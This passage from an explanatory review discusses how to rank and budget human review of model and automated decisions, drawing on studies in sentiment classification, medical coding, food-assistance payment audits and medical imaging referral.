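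Correcting the errors was harder. In SentiCoref, a Slovenian collection, the 216 selected decisions contained 90 errors. The researchers tried several remedies on these decisions. They gave Gemma 3, a language model, the classifier's answer to reconsider, with the entity's name either hidden or shown.

| Remedy | Errors fixed, of 90 | Correct decisions broken, of 126 | Net gain | Change in macro-F1 |
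|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a second classifier's answer | 24 | 59 | −35 | −3.30 |
| Average the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | −22 | −2.52 |
| Gemma 3, name hidden | 8 | 17 | −9 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3, name shown | 11 | 9 | +2 | +0.90 |

The second classifier corrected the most errors but also introduced the most new ones. It was right on 91 of the 216 decisions, while the first was right on 126. The same cases were evidently hard for both classifiers.

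Macro-F1 weights the three sentiment classes equally, however rare they are, so it rose slightly even though Gemma 3 with hidden names increased the total number of errors. All eight of its corrections were in the two rarer classes, and 16 of its 17 new errors were in the common neutral class. Perfect correction of the queue would have added 9.14 points of macro-F1. The best remedy added 0.90, with an interval from −0.28 to 2.31, so that gain is uncertain.

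The outcome depended on the data. On a collection of English political news, averaging two classifiers added 1.51 points, with an interval that excludes zero. A team would have to test a remedy on its own labelled queue before trusting it.

Models that review their own work give similarly uneven results. In *SIRIS* (2026), one model corrected 31 of its choices on review and introduced 10 new errors, while another corrected 17 and introduced 15. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared AI reviewers whose criticisms went back to the model that wrote the answer. A model reviewing its own answers detected the most errors but did not improve final accuracy, partly because 41% of its rejections left the answer unchanged. A cheaper reviewer from another model family improved accuracy most, and the researchers observed no damaging changes from its reviews.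 The paper concludes that a reviewer's precision should matter more than the number of errors it detects. The net-gain formula implies the same for any queue with few errors.

### From reviewer hours to a stopping point

A team usually knows its budget in hours. If reviewers have H hours, each case takes t minutes and there are N cases, the budget is

b = 60H/(tN).

At five minutes a case, reviewers can check 480 of 10,000 cases in 40 hours, or 4.8%. If each correction takes another 20 minutes and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they meet, they can cover only about 380 cases in the same time in the running example. A ranking that puts more errors near the top therefore slows reviewers down, and a team that sets its budget by timing checks on random cases will overestimate how many ranked cases it can review.

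*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for deciding whether the next case is worth reviewing when the budget is flexible. Let L be the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and e the probability that the output is wrong. Review is worth it if e is greater than c/L plus the probability that an error remains after review.

An error can remain after review because the reviewer missed it or because the reviewer created it. Writing the two out separately, and assuming that both do equal harm, turns the rule into

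e × r − (1 − e) × w > c/L.

The left side is the net gain from one case. For the next case in the queue, e is the error rate just below the cutoff, not the precision of the whole queue.

The table applies the rule to the running example. Reviewers correct 80% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. A review takes five minutes and fixing an error later takes ten hours, so c/L is 0.83%. The fifth column converts the time spent reviewing each slice into an equivalent number of errors.

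| Cases, riskiest first | Error rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Cost of review, in errors | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 12% | 9.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +7.9 |
| Next 400 | 7% | 22.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 | +15.3 |
| Next 500 | 3% | 12.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | +3.0 |
| Next 1,000 | 1.7% | 13.6 | 9.8 | 8.3 | −4.6 |
| Next 3,000 | 0.67% | 16.0 | 29.8 | 25.0 | −38.8 |

The team should stop after about 1,000 cases. If its reviewers never made a correct output wrong, it should continue to 2,000, and if they did so for 3% of correct outputs, it should stop at 500. Small differences in this rate, w, change the stopping point substantially, but few studies of review queues report w.

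The table also assumes that every case gets the same five minutes. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time spent but with diminishing returns. If an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to repair and c minutes to deal with if it escapes, checking pays only when the error rate is above

κ/(c − R).

With values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. For cases with a higher error rate, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. In the running example, reviewers would spend about 13 minutes on each of the 100 riskiest cases and three and a half minutes on each case ranked between 1,000 and 2,000. Every case they checked would then have the same 0.85% chance of an error getting through. The model assumes that checking never damages a correct output,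 so its optimal amount of review is higher than the table's.

### Errors that reviewers can repair

Two queues can contain the same number of errors and lead to different numbers of corrections. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test to isolate this effect in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They wrote 720 answers, half of them wrong, using facts from public collections of financial tables and scientific claims. Simulated reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144.

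One ranking used the estimated risk of error alone. The other used what Park and colleagues call review value:

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost of review.

They set repairability and impact by type of error, and gave every answer the same cost. A wrong number has an impact of 1 and a repairability of 1, because the reviewer can copy the right number from the table. An answer that overstates how widely a finding applies has an impact of 2 but a repairability of 0.09, because the evidence may not show the right scope. The reviewer therefore checks an answer with a 50% risk of a wrong number, which has a review value of 0.5, before an answer with a 90% risk of overstatement, which has a review value of 0.16.

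| Share of the 360 errors | Risk alone | Review value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Remaining after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.600 |

Almost every item in both queues was an error, so capture was at or near its maximum and couldn't distinguish the queues. But the queue ranked by risk contained about 43 errors that the reviewers could correct, while the one ranked by review value contained about 102.

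The size of that difference depends heavily on the design. The researchers planted the errors, and no person tried to repair any of them. Fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable: all of the wrong numbers and reversed directions, about half of the unsupported additions, and none of the mistaken conclusions or overstated scopes. The ranking's repairability values were based on the same error types, so they already largely matched the rules. When Park and colleagues raised the inputs to those values by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, with 0.888 of the errors remaining compared with 0.881 for risk alone. With random changes of up to 0.3, review value still did better 84% of the time.

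Withdrawing an answer also doesn't count toward the repair measure. A reviewer who can't work out the right scope of a claim may still be able to stop it from going out. If so, the two queues would have been about equally useful.

The review-value ranking favours easy repairs, which also has a drawback. When the researchers weighted the errors by impact, this ranking left 67% of the total unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk ranking. Mistaken conclusions have the highest impact in this scheme, and the rules treat none of them as repairable.

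### Errors that do more harm

If some errors matter far more than others, a team can rank cases by expected harm. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated this for a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital admissions. These codes help determine how much the hospital is paid. They weighted each wrong or missing code by how costly admissions with that code usually are. The table shows the percentage by which review reduced the weighted error, assuming reviewers correct every error in the cases they review.

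| Order of review | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.1 |
| Least confident first | 8.0 | 19.7 | 55.6 |
| Highest estimated revenue risk first | 27.2 | 43.2 | 75.4 |
| Best possible | 30.1 | 47.4 | 79.4 |

Ranking by confidence was no better than random review at a 20% budget, but it beat random review at 50%. Ranking by revenue risk more than doubled the reduction.

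Money explains only part of the revenue ranking's advantage. The ranking also had the best F1, a measure of accuracy that ignores payments, with 0.742 at a 20% budget compared with 0.679 for confidence and 0.678 for random review. The revenue score adds up the expected errors over all the codes in an admission, so it probably favours long, complicated admissions with many codes to fix. Those would take longer to review, so some of the advantage might disappear if the simulation measured its budget in hours instead of admissions.

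These reductions shrink in proportion to the share of errors that reviewers see but fail to correct. If that share is 30%, the reduction at a 20% budget falls from 43.2% to 30.2%. Chen and colleagues did not model new mistakes by reviewers, which they expect would lower the benefit further. The weighted error also does not measure money. When they removed each of 20 important codes from admissions and recalculated the US payment category, only six of the codes ever changed it.

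### Finding the error within a case

Even if a ranking identified every faulty case, the reviewer would still have to find the error in each one. A simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States shows how much difference this can make. It uses errors in benefit decisions rather than a model's errors. State agencies made some of these errors and others arose from what applicants reported, and government auditors had already recorded them.

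Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared two ways for states to check decisions before paying. In one, staff take the riskiest cases first and search chosen parts of each, such as earned income or housing costs. In the other, an AI system flags specific discrepancies, and staff check the flags in order of case risk, then search the unflagged cases. The goal was to bring a state's payment errors below 6% of benefits, the level at which federal law makes states pay part of the cost. In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the goal, risk ranking alone cost a median of about seven times as much as the method with AI flags.

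Chohlas-Wood then tested the risk ranking with perfect information about which cases contained an error. The ranking still cost a median of three times as much as the combined method. It did not show where in the case the error was or how large it was.

The assumptions explain why. Searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of fixing an error there. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags mark real errors, and reviewers fix 80% of those. Reviewers who check flags therefore fix about 7.7 errors an hour. If they know that a case has one error but have to search three parts of it, they fix one an hour.

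Nobody had built the flagging system, so these figures are guesses about how well it would work. Raising the success rate of ordinary searches to 80% reduced the cost ratio for the realistic risk ranking from about seven to 2.8. Flags would also miss some errors, such as income that an applicant never mentioned. Still, the general point applies to AI outputs, where telling a reviewer that a ten-page summary is probably wrong saves much less time than pointing to the incorrect sentence.

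### Sending people the cases they judge better

An error-risk score ranks cases by how likely the model is to be wrong, but a person may find the same cases hard. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking cases by the difference between the model's expected error and the person's. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being wrong about one scan and a doctor has a 38% chance. For another scan, the chances are 15% and 3%. Ranking by error risk puts the first scan ahead of the second, even though giving the doctor the first scan lowers the chance of error by only 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the second.

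One study tested dividing work between doctors and a model, using photographs of the eye that doctors grade for damage from diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the model alone, and about 3.5% when the images were divided between them. Part of that gain came from using the time saved on images the model handled alone to have several doctors grade the harder ones.

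In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues drew an error curve for doctors and a model working together. They used ultrasound images from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours and about 14 doctors' assessments of each patient. At every referral rate, they added the model's errors on unreferred cases to the doctors' errors on referred ones. A risk-coverage curve leaves out the doctors' errors, so it can make referring every case look best.

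Doctors also made more errors where the model was unsure, but they did better than the model in the cases where it was least certain, so referring those cases to them lowered total errors. Past a certain referral rate, total errors rose again because doctors were taking over cases that the model handled better. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system's F1 was about 4% higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone, and it took 75% less of the doctors' time.

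The best referral rate at familiar hospitals was 5% for one version of the model and 40% for another, and it rose at new hospitals and with new machines. Konuk and colleagues reported each model's results using the confidence measure that gave the lowest combined error, so the results are probably a little better than a hospital could expect.

The strongest evidence for sending uncertain cases to people comes from breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) summarises a study by Verboom and colleagues in the journal *Radiology*, which used 41,469 Dutch screening exams. An AI model decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

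The model decided 38% of the exams, and radiologists read the rest. Screening recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams for further tests and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 when radiologists read everything. The model performed worse on the exams it was uncertain about, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.87, compared with 0.96 on the others.

Radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was uncertain, Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Referral still worked, because its success depended on how radiologists and the AI compared on each group of exams. The study measured this through final recall decisions, which makes it more informative than a capture rate would have been.

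The radiologists' decisions came from screening between 2003 and 2018, when they read every exam, including the easy ones. If the model handled the low-uncertainty exams, radiologists would see only the uncertain ones and might read them differently or more slowly. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that a prospective trial should measure how much reading time the method saves.
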